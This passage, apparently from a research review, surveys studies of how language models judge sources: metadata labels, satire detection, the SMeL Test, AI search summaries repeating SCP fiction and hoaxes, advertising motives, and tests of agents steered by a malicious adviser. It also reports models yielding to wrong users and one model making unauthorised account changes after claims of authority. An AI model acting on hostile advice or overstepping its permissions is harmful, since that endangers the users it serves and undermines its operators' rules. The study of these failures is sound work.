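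A full address can also reveal what a page is about, as the end of "en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata" does, and the researchers attribute the faster fall in prediction error to such hints. The domain alone, the part that identifies the source, scored 47.2. Models trained with full addresses represented authorship and document quality more clearly in their internal activity, but "quality" here means educational value as rated by another model, and a highly rated document can still be wrong. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues say they still don't clearly understand why labels help.

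Some developers already use labels in much larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model with 196 billion parameters, trained on documents that began with a label giving their content type, language, domain and source. For the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also learned to predict the label. After that, the label served only as context. The developers cite earlier research to justify the labels. Their own controlled pretraining comparisons tested attention designs, so they report no measurement of how much the labels helped at that scale.

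### Teaching a model to name the document

A domain label at the start of a page does not enable a model to say later where it learned a fact. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to teach models to do this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They generated 100,000 short documents about invented people, with each fact in only one document. Each document had an identifier made from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".

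The researchers first continued pretraining TinyLlama 1.1B, a very small open model, on the documents with their identifiers. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions and cite the right identifier, using facts from half of the documents, and tested whether it could do the same for the other half.

Whether labelling helped depended on where the identifier was placed. A single identifier at the start or end of the document failed, probably because the model linked it to the document as a whole and not to each fact. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better. The model then named the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. It also answered 88.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.9% for a model trained without identifiers. But the repetition made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary writing. Another method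 avoided the repetition by putting the identifier once at the end and teaching the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

A model that could name its sources might be able to discard what it had learned from a website later found to be fraudulent. Khalifa and colleagues did not test this, and no two of their documents contradicted each other. To reduce the overhead, they suggest adding identifiers only to sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia, but the model would then be unable to name the sources it most needs to doubt.

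### Does the model believe better sources more?

None of these experiments tested which claim a model judges true when a reliable source and an unreliable one conflict. Higher benchmark scores do not show that a model trusts reliable sources more, because it can also score higher by learning more from every source, good and bad. Steering does not show this either, because a model might answer like a trivia site after one address and like 4chan after another without believing either more. Describing a label correctly would not be enough, since Slocum and colleagues' models recognised notices marking a document as false and still absorbed many of its claims.

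TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is the closest that Gao and colleagues' results come to a test of belief. MeCo raised the 1.6-billion-parameter model's score from 35.2 to 38.5, but slightly lowered scores at the other three sizes. In the comparison of training schedules, the model trained with labels until the end had the highest TruthfulQA score, 41.0, but performed worst overall. The ordinary model's score also fell during training, from 39.1 after 16 billion tokens to 35.2 after 160 billion, so the benchmark provides little evidence about trust.

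Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, came closer by using questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They pretrained models on news articles, with or without labels giving the web address, country and continent. At test time, they included the question's country in the prompt for both kinds of model, and counted how often a model's preference shifted towards the right answer for each of two countries. Training with labels raised this rate from 6.0% to 7.8% at one billion parameters and from 21.4% to 24.1% at three billion. So labels can help a model keep competing claims apart, but because both answers were true in their own country, the test didn't require choosing which source to believe.

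An experiment on reliability could use this design. Researchers would choose two groups of websites that make yes-or-no claims the model could check against other training text. One group would be right on 90% of these claims and the other on 60%. The researchers would then add several thousand invented claims. For each one, a site in one group would affirm the claim and a site in the other would deny it, equally often and in matching words. Each group would affirm half of the claims, so that any habit the model had of answering "yes" could not affect the result.

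They would pretrain four models on this text: one with real domains as labels, one with a random string for each domain, one with the same meaningless label on every document, and one with no labels. All four would finish training on unlabelled text, then answer questions about the invented claims with no source mentioned. If a claim starts at even odds and the sites' errors are independent, the updating rule gives odds of (0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.6/0.4), or 6 to 1, in favour of the more reliable site's version, a probability of about 0.86. A model that ignored sources would stay near 0.5.

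The researchers would also repeat each question with a domain in the prompt. If the answers changed with the domain but stayed near 0.5 without one, the model would have learned from the labels which sources make which claims, but not which sources to believe. Comparing real domains with random strings would show whether a site's reputation in other people's writing matters as well as its record.

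The unreliable sites would have to repeat their other claims as often as the reliable sites did. Otherwise the model might favour the reliable sites only because their facts appeared more often, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment.

Gao and colleagues needed about two days on 32 Nvidia H100 processors to train each of their main models, so training four models of that size is feasible and would take about eight days on the same machines.

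## Can models tell satire and fiction from fact, and do they act on it?

A label such as a web domain is useful only if the model can infer from it how to treat the text. A model given an Onion article can fail to recognise it as satire, or recognise the satire and still repeat the claims in an answer. If the article was in its training text, the model may also have learned the claims as facts. A model can avoid one of these failures and still make the others.

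### Recognising satire

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) reports a hard test of whether some very recent models can recognise satire. The models had to classify single sentences from Romanian satirical and ordinary news sites as satirical or factual, with the names of people, places and organisations replaced by tags. The researchers also made versions with some words in English, German, French or Italian, because many Romanians living abroad mix languages.

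The answers were scored by macro-F1, which gives the satirical and factual classes equal weight, so a model can't do well by always giving the same answer. Random guessing would score roughly 50%.

| Model | Original Romanian | Mixed languages, versions approved by human checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 61.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 58.3 |
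| GPT-6.1 Sol | not tested | 59.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned on the task | 78.3 | 72.6 |

Many of the errors were false alarms. Gemma 3 27B labeled 76% of the factual Romanian sentences as satirical, and GPT-5 mini mislabeled 26% to 30% of the factual sentences in mixed languages. Errors at that rate would make a model a poor filter for training data. If one sentence in a hundred were satirical, and a model flagged 70% of the satirical sentences and 28% of the factual ones, only about one flagged sentence in 40 would be satire.

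The scores are a poor guide to how these models would treat a whole Onion article. If Searle is right that nothing in the wording marks a text as fiction, a reader needs context to recognize it, and this test removes the publication, the headline, the rest of the article and the names. The right-hand column is also based on variants of no more than 50 original sentences, so small differences between models mean little.

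Classifiers trained for a narrower task can do well on short texts. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2025), in *WISE*, trained small language models on 20,000 titles of Reddit posts, half satire and half misleading or manipulated content. The best model, with only 33 million parameters, sorted 87.6% correctly. But a classifier may learn the habits of particular publishers. Smădu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by McHardy and others in which satire detectors relied on superficial cues to the source. Such a detector would be little use on a satirical site absent from its training data.

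Whole articles give a model much more context. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, collected 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from the Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site. They asked models what real event, person or habit each article mocked, and how the satire worked. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5. On 100 Betoota articles, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 for identifying the target and at least 4.9 for explaining the satire.

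Four open models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged only about 1.7 to 2.3 for the target. They often restated the article's invented characters and events as literal fact, even though the question assumed the article was satire.

Small models explained the satire better when the prompt asked them to separate what the narrator presents on the surface from what the author means. With this prompt, the score for Llama 3.1 8B's explanations of Onion articles rose from 2.9 to 3.8, while GPT-5.6 had almost no room to improve. The prompt was based on the idea of an unreliable narrator from literary theory, but a plain prompt with the same four steps worked about as well or better.

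These marks come from one judge, which had no reference answers. When the researchers marked 50 of the Llama answers themselves, they gave higher marks than the judge but ranked the answers similarly. This limited evidence suggests that strong current models understand most whole satirical articles when asked about the satire. However, users rarely ask about satire and are more likely to ask a practical question, such as how many rocks to eat.

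### The SMeL Test

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), short for Synthetic Media Literacy Test, measured how models use poor sources when answering a question about something else. The models tested date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so all are well behind the best models of late 2026.

The researchers had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so no model could have learned the answers beforehand. The documents imitated Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan and fanfiction.net, and some were rambling, conspiratorial texts with no identified author. In one pair of documents, a Britannica-style article gives a disability institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a mother in a fan-fiction story recalls reading that it was $9.5 billion.

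Each document came with a web address or other source label, among irrelevant web pages like those a search might return. The model then had one of three tasks:

- **Ignoring a dubious source.** The only relevant document is a 4chan post, a piece of fan fiction or an unattributed tract, and the model should answer "I don't know".
- **Resolving a contradiction.** A good source and a poor one give slightly different figures, and the model should give the good source's figure.
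- **Active filtering.** The model writes a factual summary with access to both kinds of source, and should leave out a fact that appears only in the poor one.

In every task, the prompt asked the model to evaluate the quality of its sources and discard the less trustworthy ones. These are the error rates when the poor source was fan fiction and the good one, where there was one, was Britannica:

| Model | Lone source | Contradiction | Summary |
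|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 99.8% | 14% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 98% | 4% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 2% | 34% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 3% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 7% | 7% |

No model had an error rate below 35% when its only source was dubious, whatever the type of source. The lowest rate was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37% on 4chan posts. Most of the other models repeated the dubious source's claim more than 90% of the time.

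The same models did far better when a good source contradicted the poor one, so they must have detected some difference in quality. They could also identify the better sources when asked separately, but they did not reliably use that distinction when answering.

The last four models in the table, which write out their reasoning before they answer, made many fewer errors on contradictions. Their advantage in summaries was smaller and less consistent. Size helped little within a family of models. On the same contradictions between Britannica and fan fiction, Gemma 3 erred on 24% with 4 billion parameters and 23% with 27 billion, while Llama 3.3 70B erred on 33% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 26%. Some models also responded to the order of the documents, which has nothing to do with their reliability. The Llama models favoured whichever source came first, while GPT-4o often favoured the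 last.

Early in its reasoning for one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified a document from fanfiction.net as creative writing that it should use only if something else corroborated it. Nothing did, but its draft still mentioned that the agency might offer grants, and the finished summary named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story. Gemini stopped discounting the fan fiction within one answer, whereas Hovland and Weiss's students took four weeks to stop discounting Pravda.

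### Which of these errors matter?

Repeating a lone dubious source is less foolish than a 99% error rate suggests. Suppose an agency's budget could be any of 1,000 equally likely figures, and a source that is right 10% of the time names one of them. If its errors are random, the updating rule gives that figure a probability of 10% and every other figure less than 0.1%. The source's figure is probably wrong, but it is easily the best guess, so a model that had to guess should repeat it. These models could answer "I don't know", so the task tests both whether a model notices that the source is weak and whether it holds back a weak guess.

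The instructions could also have been clearer. Ahdritz and Kleiman say they told models to ignore any source that is not unambiguously trustworthy, but the printed prompt refers only to sources that are "less trustworthy". When only one document bears on the question, it isn't obvious what to compare it with.

The Reddit results in the summary task raise a similar difficulty. When the documents came from Reddit and the New York Times, o3 used the fact found only on Reddit in 87% of its summaries. But a Reddit post about a government agency is an ordinary assertion, possibly by someone who works there, and no other document contradicted it. A careful writer might include the fact and name the source, but would have less reason to copy from fan fiction.

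The researchers repeated the contradiction task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from a site that fact-checkers or Wikipedia had marked as unreliable. They inserted conflicting versions of a trivial invented detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into the two articles in each pair. GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20% on the synthetic documents to 29% on the real articles, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 32% to 43%. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the real articles were harder to tell apart because both were written as news.

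Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to give the Reuters answer in 24% of the pairs it was given. In most of these cases (22% of all pairs) it answered "I don't know", so it followed the worse source in at most about 2%. When the researchers asked it to explain these refusals, it typically wrote that Reuters was more trustworthy but that the documents conflicted. It was too cautious, which is much safer than being gullible for a reader who wants facts.

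### Rocks, glue and a crab with a human head

The SMeL Test's hardest task closely resembles a problem on the open web. Google explained its May 2024 advice about eating rocks partly as a "data void", a question on which there is little serious content. Practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before screenshots of the answer spread, and the search system had little to draw on except satire, much as the SMeL models had only a piece of fan fiction.

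Around the same time, AI Overviews told users to put glue on pizza to keep the cheese on, apparently because of a facetious Reddit post. According to GZERO Media, Google called such answers isolated incidents and removed some of them by hand. Ahdritz and Kleiman report that in July 2025 the feature was still switched off for the offending queries. This prevents those particular errors but doesn't help the feature recognize other jokes. In *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, the programmer Willison blamed the models themselves and called gullibility "a fundamental trait of all LLMs".

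The person who knows most about a subject can still be joking about it. The author Chuck Wendig would normally be the best source on his own pets. He has no cat, but he needed only weeks to get Google's summaries to include the claim that he had one that spoke limited Cantonese, according to PC Gamer.

Google had a larger failure in June 2026. The SCP Foundation is a collaborative website of horror fiction about a secret organisation that captures supernatural objects and creatures, and its writers describe each one in a dry research file. Harrison Dupré found at least 20 searches for which AI Overviews presented these inventions as fact (*Google's AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities Are Real*, 2026). The summary for SCP-565, or "Ed's Head", described a human head that walks the seabed like a crab and that DNA and dental records had linked to a dead man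 named Edward Belltram. It then referred readers to the "official" document.

Another entry, SCP-426, is a toaster that causes anyone who mentions it to speak of it in the first person. Google's summary began, "Hello, I am SCP-426", and then described the harm the toaster had done to its victims. Some summaries used words such as "lore" or "universe", but very few said that the entries were fiction, even though the SCP Foundation's own site has a prominent disclaimer.

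Someone who types "SCP-565" into a search engine is probably a fan, and people often talk about fiction as if it were real. Most readers would accept "a detective who lived in Baker Street" as an answer to who Sherlock Holmes was. The toaster's greeting could even be the model playing along. But a child who has seen a frightening clip and wants to know if it is real would type the same words, and one sentence identifying the entry as fiction would serve both the child and the fan.

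It is hard to say how common the problem was, because Harrison Dupré went looking for examples and did not report how many searches produced a proper label. It may have quickly become less common. The Next Web's *Google’s AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026) notes that when another outlet, Digital Trends, retried the searches, some of the summaries called the entities fictional. WinBuzzer's *Google AI Overviews State Some Fiction-Content as Facts* (2026) adds that later checks could not reproduce one of the SCP-565 summaries, and that Google's separate, more chatbot-like AI Mode labelled the entry as fictional. Google may have partly fixed the problem, or its summaries may vary from one search to the next.

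### When an invention borrows a trusted form

The fan fiction in the SMeL Test is easy to recognise by its style, but SCP entries imitate laboratory records and Onion articles imitate news, because they need the imitation to be frightening or funny. A model that judges documents by their style will make its worst mistakes on the most skilful imitations. The comparison with human fact-checkers found that earlier models relied heavily on a formal, objective tone when they rated credibility.

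The researcher Osmanovic Thunström tested this weakness by inventing bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by too much screen time. Smithsonian Magazine reports that her team published two blog posts about it in early 2024, along with two preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed) whose lead author had a name that translates as "lying loser".

The papers contained plenty of other warnings. According to Mind Matters, which quotes an April 2026 report in Nature by Chris Stokel-Walker, the papers' author worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent Californian city, and the acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy, from *Star Trek*. The papers also said that "this entire paper is made up". The condition's name was another clue, because only psychiatry uses the ending "-mania".

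Within weeks, chatbots were describing the invented condition as real. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an intriguing and relatively rare condition, Google's Gemini advised users to see an ophthalmologist, and Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000, according to The Slop. Developers could not have retrained most models in that time, so the chatbots had probably found the pages through search. If so, the document they used may have contained the admission that the paper was made up.

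In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said she had not expected the systems to take preprints so seriously, since anything can end up on a preprint server. But the experiment had no comparison group. The team released both blog posts and preprints about the same disease, so we can't tell how much the academic format affected the chatbots' answers. Bixonimania was also another data void, because nobody else had written about it.

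A 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health is more informative about format because it tested false medical claims in different kinds of text, including hospital notes and social media discussions. According to a summary of the study quoted by the claim-checking site Lenz, some leading systems repeat false health information when it comes in realistic medical language. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reproduces a similar remark by a researcher named Omar, who told Nature that models make more errors when a text looks professional and reads as if a doctor wrote it.

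Giving some weight to a professional format is reasonable because most discharge notes come from hospitals, and doctors are right about medicine more often than strangers on social media are. Under the updating rule, a format is evidence to the extent that honest experts use it more often than hoaxers do. If 90% of genuine medical reports look professional but only 10% of hoaxes do, a professional look multiplies the odds that a report is genuine by nine. The odds don't change if 90% of hoaxes look professional too.

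Language models have made imitation easy. Elliott (2026) observes in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* that fakes that once took a lot of effort now take almost none. Elliott, an investigative reporter at ProPublica, was finishing a story when Google's AI answers convinced him that he had missed something important. The trail led to a real company's fictional website. The phone numbers listed online for a multinational oil storage company also belonged to a Houston baklava caterer, a taxi service near Dallas and an obstetrician's office.

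Elliott's phone numbers and the Starfleet professor are giveaways, like the satraps that exposed the Donation of Constantine as a forgery. A model that reads a medical paper's acknowledgements could catch such details, and current models certainly know what Starfleet is, so the failure more likely came from not checking than from not knowing.

A hoax written as a scientific paper can also gain what looks like independent support. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* recounts that three researchers in India cited the bixonimania preprints as legitimate in a paper for Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026. Until then, a model that compared several documents could have found a reviewed article that seemed to confirm the preprints, though its only evidence was the preprints themselves. Old hoaxes can mislead models too. The Decoder describes a Google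 summary that explained how "Kyloren syndrome" passes from mothers to children, although a blogger called Neuroskeptic had invented the syndrome seven years earlier to expose poor standards in scientific publishing.

### Do models learn invented events as facts?

Models also train on a good deal of fiction, including amateur stories from fanfiction.net. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) studied how models learn from accounts of events that never happened. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events with plausible people and places, outline each one, and use each outline to write news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They then continued training several Llama 3 and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text.

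They then asked multiple-choice questions about the events, keeping only those that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the relevant document. The models' accuracy rose during training, and larger models scored higher. Accuracy did not improve in this way when models trained on the web text alone. So a small share of invented material was enough to teach a model some of its content, without any practice at answering the questions.

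The models learned most from varied documents about the same events. They learned least from the outlines, which list the invented facts plainly, even though the model came close to memorising them. Fans retell the events of a popular fictional universe in many forms, so models may not treat those events as mere stories.

Some of the improvement did not come from learning the particular facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues left a third of the events out of training, and the model still got better at questions about those events, though by slightly less. The model may have learned what kinds of people, places and details GPT-4o tends to invent, which would help it pick out the likely answer. The researchers could not separate this effect from real learning of the facts.

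Their documents describe fictional events, but none of them reads as a story, and a model has little reason to doubt an encyclopedia entry about an unfamiliar event. The experiment is therefore closer to bixonimania than to a novel. It doesn't show whether a model would learn less from the same events in a short story. A sensible reader should, although Marsh's readers often picked up false facts from fiction. Slocum and colleagues found that an explicit instruction to pretend, which few novels include, could stop a model from internalising false claims.

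The questions would also need to change to separate knowing what a text says from believing it. A reader of *The Red and the Green* can say where Murdoch's lieutenant was pottering without believing that he existed, and a multiple-choice question about an invented event does not distinguish between the two. A better test would put the same invented claims into short stories for some models and news reports for others, equally often. Researchers would then ask each model both what happens in the text and what is true, preferably in a practical task where the model has to rely on the answer. A model that had learned the genre along with the claim would answer the question about the story correctly but not use the claim in the practical task.

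## Do models take account of a speaker's motives and expertise?

Even an author who sincerely claims to be stating facts can deserve little weight if they gain when readers believe them. Advertisers and campaigners are usually in this position. People check whether a speaker is benevolent as well as competent, and researchers have begun to test whether language models do the same.

### A formula for interested advice

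In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared models with a formula for how a rational listener should treat advice from someone with a stake in it. The formula comes from psychological research described in *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication*. It treats speakers as caring partly about the listener and partly about themselves:

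joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The speaker predicts what a trusting listener would do after each possible remark, then chooses a remark with probability proportional to exp(β × expected joint reward). Remarks with a higher expected joint reward are therefore more likely, and a larger β makes the speaker favour them more consistently. The listener then judges the product by comparing how probable the advice would be if the product were good and if it were bad.

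Suppose a credit card is worth +1 to you if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and an acquaintance can either recommend it or say nothing. Let β be 3, and let a referral bonus be worth 1 to whoever earns it. The formula then gives:

| Speaker | Chance of recommending a good card | Chance of recommending a bad card | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the card is good, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
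| Friend (λ = 0.8), no bonus | 0.92 | 0.08 | 11.0 | 0.92 |
| Friend, bonus | 0.95 | 0.14 | 6.7 | 0.87 |
| Stranger (λ = 0.2), no bonus | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| Stranger, bonus | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.1 | 0.53 |

The bonus makes the stranger's advice almost worthless but only slightly reduces the value of the friend's. A bonus ten times as large would reduce even the friend's ratio to about 1.03. If λ is 0, the speaker is equally likely to recommend a good card and a bad one, so the ratio is exactly 1. The ratio is also close to 1 for the mattress maker who praises a mattress. In the full formula, the listener is also unsure of λ and of the speaker's reward, and averages over the possibilities.

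### From invented scenarios to real advertisements

Wu and colleagues first tested whether models treat advice differently from information that nobody meant them to have. In a two-player game, two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a cluttered image contained. They then received a number from a player who had seen an easier image, either the player's advice, which could be dishonest, or the player's real answer, obtained by spying.

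Both models moved further towards the spied answer than towards the advice, as people do. The models also followed the other player more when the two shared the reward than when they competed. People moved only about a third of the way towards the other player's number, whereas the models often moved more than 60% of the way when they wrote out their reasoning first. Moving that far may be sensible, since the models' first guesses were right less than half the time.

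The next test used short scenarios. In one, your partner, a close friend, a neighbour or a stranger recommends a credit card and will earn $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if you sign up. Others involved doctors paid by a drug company and estate agents who earn commission. For each of the 16 combinations of speaker and payment, the model rated the product from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, it rated how much the speaker cared about the listener and how much the payment would matter to the speaker. The researchers put those two ratings into the formula and measured how closely its predictions correlated with the product ratings. A high correlation means that the model's opinion of the product follows from its opinion of the speaker, though either opinion could be wrong.

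Four leading models of the time, none trained to reason before answering, had correlations between 0.79 and 0.91. Their ratings also correlated with people's at 0.92 or higher. Three small models did worse, at 0.29 to 0.61. Reasoning models were less consistent, with o1 and o3-mini at about 0.7 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 did well when the prompt cast it as the listener (0.79), but its correlation fell to −0.14 when a user described the same conversation and asked for its opinion. The figures for the reasoning models are less precise because the researchers ran them only ten times per condition.

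Wu and colleagues then took 300 sponsor messages from YouTube videos and had GPT-4o remove the brand names. Models rated each product, how much the sponsorship deal benefited the channel, and how much the channel cared about its viewers. In one version, the prompt ended with a reminder to consider the channel's intentions and incentives. The ranges below cover four ways of putting the question:

| Model | Correlation with the formula, scenarios (average) | Real advertisements | Real advertisements, with the reminder |
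|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The researchers conclude that the models' vigilance weakens in realistic text, partly because other details distract the models. The reminder helped, which supports this. The researchers also report lower correlations for long messages than for short ones, but six of the 24 figures in that comparison are zero to about fifteen decimal places. Real ratings are very unlikely to produce such values, so the calculation probably failed in those cases.

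A less worrying explanation could account for much of the drop. The scenarios state the payment outright, and their speakers range from a partner who earns nothing to a stranger who earns $1,000. Every YouTube message comes from a paid stranger, so the speakers' motives vary much less, while the products vary a great deal. Even a perfectly vigilant reader would base many of the ratings on the product. The study also has no human ratings of the advertisements, so people might have done no better.

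The correlation also can't show whether a model gives advertisements too much weight overall. A model could rate every product 20 points too high without changing its correlation. A more direct test would be to present the same message once as a paid advertisement and once as an unpaid customer's review, then compare the model's ratings.

Models may also think too well of people in general. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared people's ratings of motives with ratings from Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models simulating survey respondents, and its title gives the direction of the difference. A model that made the same mistake about advisers would set λ too high. Advertising can affect a chatbot from the other side too, when its developer earns money from the products it recommends, a conflict of interest that Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine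 in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*

### Advocates who say only true things

Advocacy raises a problem that a credit card recommendation does not, because a campaigner can mislead readers with only true statements by choosing which facts to mention.

Suppose a study finds in favour of a drug 70% of the time if the drug works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Three favourable studies picked at random would multiply the odds that the drug works by about 12.7. Now suppose a campaigner has ten studies and will publicise three favourable ones if at least three exist. The campaigner will almost certainly have three if the drug works, but also has a 62% chance of having three if it doesn't. The same three studies, all genuine, now multiply the odds by only about 1.6. A reader who checked every citation and found it accurate would still be badly misled unless they asked what the campaigner had left out.

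Wu and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because their speakers give simple recommendations. An advocate may also be sincere and care about the reader as well as the cause, in which case a low λ misdescribes the problem.

### Teachers' intentions

Teachers also choose what to say for its effect on the listener, but usually for the listener's benefit. *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, July 2026) describes tests of whether models understand language teachers' intentions. With the paper's prompt, which directs a model to consider the teacher's aims and incentives, the models' responses had a correlation of 0.94 with a rational formula in invented scenarios, but 0.29 to 0.35 on real teaching material.

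The comparison figures can't count as independent evidence. The paper reports correlations for ten models judging tutors' recommendations, and all match Wu and colleagues' results for credit cards, medicine and houses to three decimal places. Its comparison figures for GPT-4o and Claude on real teaching material likewise match theirs for YouTube advertisements. Different tasks would not produce identical numbers, so the paper doesn't show how much its prompt improved on any baseline.

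Its standard of good judgement is also doubtful. For Chen and colleagues, a student should ideally change their mind less after a teacher deliberately corrects them than after accidentally seeing the teacher's own translation. This makes sense if the teacher is a rival who might mislead the student. But in half the conditions the teacher and student share a goal, so a deliberate correction should count for at least as much.

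### Advisers who want the task to fail

Bad advice matters more when a model acts on it. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as following links or buying goods. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to an adviser whose intentions they don't know. They first released the paper in February and updated it in October with newer models.

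The agents had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, choose the best of several online listings without falling for a scam, or choose the one proposed code change that fixed a security flaw. At each step, another model, GPT-5, sent a message that the agent's instructions described as a suggestion from an external adviser. GPT-5 knew the right answer. Its own hidden instructions were either to help or to steer the agent away from that answer. The six agents included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. On average, they succeeded at these rates:

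| Task | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe download (4 tasks) | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Online listings (10 tasks) | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Code changes (10 tasks) | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% |

An agent that did well without an adviser could still do badly with a malicious one. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on the download tasks fell from 75% without an adviser to zero with a malicious one, although it lost only ten points on the code tasks. There were only four download tasks, so a single model's score on them is a rough guide.

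Some trust in the adviser is reasonable, since a helpful one raised the success rate by 20 points. But a malicious one cut it by about 40 points, so listening as these agents did helps on average only if at least two-thirds of advisers are honest. That may be true of colleagues, but it is a risky assumption about strangers sending messages on a website.

The agents could often tell good advice from bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal), the average was −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The researchers blame naive trust for the agents following bad advice anyway, and suggest that training models to please users may have encouraged that trust. The SMeL Test also found models that could identify the better source but still used the worse one. Asking a model to rate an action may prompt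 it to examine the advice, so the ratings don't prove that the agents had noticed the danger when they acted. Making agents evaluate advice separately recovered most of the lost performance.

### Is the user correcting the model or misleading it?

Users also give testimony when they tell a model that its answer is wrong. A model that always gives way is easy to mislead, but one that never does can't learn from its mistakes. To test for both problems, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, chose questions that each model answered the same way every time, some correctly and some incorrectly. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer where the model had been right, and for the correct answer where it had been wrong.

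They measured how well a model told the two cases apart with a statistic from signal detection theory, the study of decisions under uncertainty:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is how often the model gives way when the user is right, F is how often it gives way when the user is wrong, and z converts each proportion to a position on the normal curve. A model that gives way to 80% of right users and 20% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.7. One that gives way to 90% of right users and 70% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 0.8, even though it accepts more valid corrections.

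The newest models in the study, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, gave way to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations, and their d′ was between 1.5 and 1.8. Three Ministral 3 models gave way 53% to 81% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2 55% to 97%, depending on the kind of pressure. Their d′ stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave way almost always, whether or not the user was right. Every model except the two GPT-6 models accepted at least 79% of valid corrections, which could be mistaken for open-mindedness without the tests in which the user was wrong.

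The user sometimes claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a textbook the model could not look up. Compared with plain disagreement, citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give way, and made four worse at distinguishing users who were right from those who were wrong. The textbooks were well-known real ones when the user was right and invented ones when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real titles could have used them to make this distinction better. More forceful wording made little difference, and made the GPT-6 models less likely to give way.

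A second experiment put the models in charge of customer accounts. Their instructions allowed them to change a user's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five models, including Llama, never broke this rule in 960 conversations each without valid verification. Ministral 3 3B made unauthorised changes in 58 of 672, and 45 of these followed a claim of authority. So giving way on factual questions did not predict giving way on actions. This makes sense because the customer-service model has an explicit rule and a message that settles whether the rule is met, while a model arguing about a legal question has to judge how much weight to give the user's word.

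### Scientists and spiritual leaders

A well-meaning speaker is a useful source only if they also know the subject, and people's knowledge is usually limited to certain subjects. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (November 2026), Guan tested whether six models trust experts only on the subjects they know. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.3 70B, all well behind the best models when the paper was published.

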